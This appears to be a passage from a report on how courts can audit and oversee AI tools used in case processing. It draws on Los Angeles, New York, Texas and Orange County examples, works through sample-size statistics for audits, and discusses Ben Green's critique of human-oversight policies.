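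NCSC's advice on saving money could make errors harder to catch. Some AI services charge by the amount of text they process, so the guide suggests, for example, sending the five most relevant pages of a document instead of all 50, which can cut usage by up to 80%. The tool then cannot mention anything on the other 45 pages, and someone has to know the document well enough to choose the right five. The guide also recommends cheaper models for simple tasks. That is sensible if the court has tested them on the task, but a court that switches only to save money may spend more on correcting mistakes than it saves.

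### Sharing the checking with lawyers and software

Courts can also ask other people to do the checking. Under a New York rule called Part 161, in effect since June 2026, lawyers may use AI in court papers without disclosing it but are expected to review those papers carefully (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). Williams explains that where a judge adopts the model rule, it also applies to people without lawyers. This takes few court resources, but a self-represented litigant may have no access to a legal database and no training in reading cases. Because nobody has to disclose AI use, clerks cannot single out AI-written papers for closer review.

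Software can take over some of the work. Williams describes a test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of AI systems that look for citation errors in legal briefs. The systems reliably found cases that did not exist, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The one that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a clerk using it would spend over half of the follow-up time on false alarms. Such a check could be worthwhile even in a very busy court if it were used only to find invented cases.

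Evidence that a tool is reliable can also reduce how much checking it needs. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. Williams found that New York's lawyers and judges have little such evidence. A court would have to pay for monitoring before it could safely cut its reviews.

### How many cases an audit needs

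Suppose 4% of a court's decisions contain a serious error, the same as the rate of disqualifying defects in Los Angeles. If auditors read *n* cases chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one error is:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

If the error rate is 4%, auditors who read ten randomly chosen cases have only a 34% chance of finding an error. For a 95% chance, they need to read 74 cases, the smallest n for which 0.96ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If they read 74 cases and find no errors, the court can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 4%.

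Finding an error does not tell the court how common errors are. One error in 74 cases is consistent with a rate anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. To measure the rate or detect a change, auditors have to read many more cases. The hours in this table assume three readers per file at 14.1 minutes each, as in the Los Angeles audit:

| What the court wants to know | Cases needed | Hours of reading |
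|---|---|---|
| Whether errors occur, with a 95% chance of finding one | 74 | 52 |
| The error rate, to within 2 percentage points | 369 | 260 |
| The error rate, to within 1 percentage point | 1,476 | 1,041 |
| Whether the rate has doubled from 4% to 8%, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 553 before and 553 after | 780 |

These figures also assume that the readers never miss an error. If they caught only 80% of errors, they would need to read 93 cases instead of 74 to have the same chance of finding an error. Using a single reader would cut the hours by two-thirds, but that reader would probably miss more errors.

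A small court would have to sample almost as many cases as a large one. A court with 30,000 debt cases a year would have to sample 74, or 0.25%, while a court with 300 would have to sample 66, or 22%. The small court could combine several years of cases, but it would learn about a faulty tool much later. Small courts could instead pool their cases and share auditors, as long as they used the same tool in the same way.

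Williams argues that sampling statistics do not apply to documents written by generative AI. Such statistics work for software that sorts a fixed set of files into relevant and irrelevant, because each file has a right answer. But each draft ruling is unique, so a good score on one does not show that the next is sound. This is a convincing objection to giving a drafting tool an overall accuracy rate. A court can still count specific faults, such as invented cases or misquoted statutes, in a random sample of orders, though the count would miss other problems, such as weak reasoning.

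### Auditing the reviewers as well as the tool

An audit that checks only final decisions can't separate the tool's mistakes from the staff's. If the error rate is low, the tool may be accurate or the staff may be good at correcting it. To find out which, the court has to know what the tool recommended and what staff did with the recommendation. NCSC's guide tells courts to require audit logs and decision logs from vendors. A useful log would record the software version, its output, the final decision and any reason for an override.

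Software can record most of this automatically, so most of the time goes into reading the records. Auditors should sample both the recommendations that staff overrode and those they accepted, because the errors that matter most are in the accepted ones.

Measuring how often staff catch the tool's mistakes takes far more cases than measuring the final error rate. If a tool gives a wrong recommendation in 7% of files, an audit of 74 files would include only about five mistakes. To collect 50, auditors would have to read about 714 files, which would take three readers roughly 500 hours. The estimated share of mistakes caught could still be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

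Testing attorneys with old files is cheaper. A court could put 50 files with known defects among 200 sound ones and ask attorneys to review them at their normal pace. The review would take about 17 hours at four minutes per file, plus the time to prepare the files. Attorneys might be more careful if they knew about the test, so the court would learn more by mixing the files into their ordinary work, with safeguards to prevent anyone from issuing a real order on a test file.

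New York's court system already keeps some of the records that monitoring would need. Williams reports that it retains the prompts that judges and staff write, and that these are subject to audit and disclosure. But the interim policy does not require audits of them, set up a way to report errors or fund either. The prompts would show what staff asked for, but not whether they corrected the answer.

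### Reporting errors and sharing tests

Staff in Orange County can give each of EVA's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and experts on court procedure update the source material when an answer is wrong. Employees who already maintained that material do most of this work, so the extra cost is low. But EVA serves new employees, who are the least likely to recognise a wrong answer. Their thumbs up is weak evidence that an answer is correct, so the experts should also check some of the answers that nobody complained about.

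Texas made more use of its staff's corrections. Clerks could not keep up with electronic filings, so the courts bought software that checks whether a filing meets the minimum standards. They tried it on one type of case and had staff review every decision at first. The vendor's model was right about 60% of the time before it learned from the courts' own data. It now performs better than people, according to Casey Kennedy, director of information services for the Texas courts, and staff spend less time on review. NCSC's account of the project does not give the final accuracy.

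The clerks already had good records of how long each filing took, so the courts could measure the time saved. But the faster software also put pressure on the staff who handle filings next. When it ran all weekend, they arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings. The courts now run it only during business hours, giving up some speed to protect those staff.

Monitoring also depends on the contract. NCSC advises courts to require advance notice of changes to a vendor's model and the right to test the new version before accepting it. Without these terms, a model change can make an audit out of date without the court knowing. A large court may have the bargaining power to get them, while a small one might have to accept the vendor's standard contract. A state court administration could negotiate for all its courts at once.

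Courts could also share the cost of testing. Williams proposes public benchmarks (sets of test questions with agreed answers) and software that lets an organisation run the same tests on its own confidential files. Without shared tests, each court repeats the work on a few documents with its own method, and courts cannot compare results. Williams wants computing researchers to build the tests with legal experts, but does not say who would pay to keep them current.

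Shared tests cannot replace local ones. In Texas, a model that was right on 60% of filings at first became much more accurate with data from each clerk's office, so its score in one place would have been a poor guide to its performance in another. A national body could save each court the cost of designing a test by writing one and supplying the software, but each court would still need to establish the right answers for a sample of its own cases.

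### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly. The promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool. It also moves the blame from the officials and companies responsible for the tool to the employee who failed to correct it.

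New York's policy has some of the features that worry Green. It makes every user accountable for the final product but does not require the court system to measure whether users can find the errors. Williams makes a similar criticism of AI rules for lawyers and gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The law firm had a written policy that required independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer still filed papers with invented content. The policy let the firm show that it had taken precautions, but it did not specify how much checking the task needed.

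Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For a court, this would mean testing its own reviewers with the tool, at their normal working speed, before relying on them in real cases.

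One objection to refusing a tool is that the existing process also makes errors. If the Los Angeles court waited for proof that attorneys could oversee the Default Assistant, it would keep granting the defective requests that its staff now miss. A tool with imperfect oversight might still lead to fewer wrong judgments. On this view, a court should compare the tool with what its staff do now and adopt it if the results are better.

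Under Green's proposal, a court could offer that comparison as part of the evidence. The weaker part of the reply is the assumption that the only alternatives are the tool and the current process. Los Angeles could also introduce a checklist or hire three more clerks, and it should compare the tool with those options too. The reply is also less useful for a tool that creates a new kind of error, such as a drafting tool that invents cases, because the existing process may have few such errors to reduce.

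The cost of producing evidence is a more serious difficulty. A large court could afford a test with 250 old files, but a court with three judges might struggle to find people to prepare them. If every court had to produce its own evidence, the courts that most need help would get it last. A state or national body could run the main tests and leave each court to do a shorter check with its own staff. This would still meet Green's requirement for evidence, but someone would have to fund it.

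Satterthwaite describes a randomised trial, already under way in Pakistan, that compares judges who have an AI tool called JudgeGPT with judges who do not. The trial could show whether the tool changes judges' productivity and the quality of their rulings. If judges with the tool finish more cases, the researchers will also need to find out whether they check each case less carefully.
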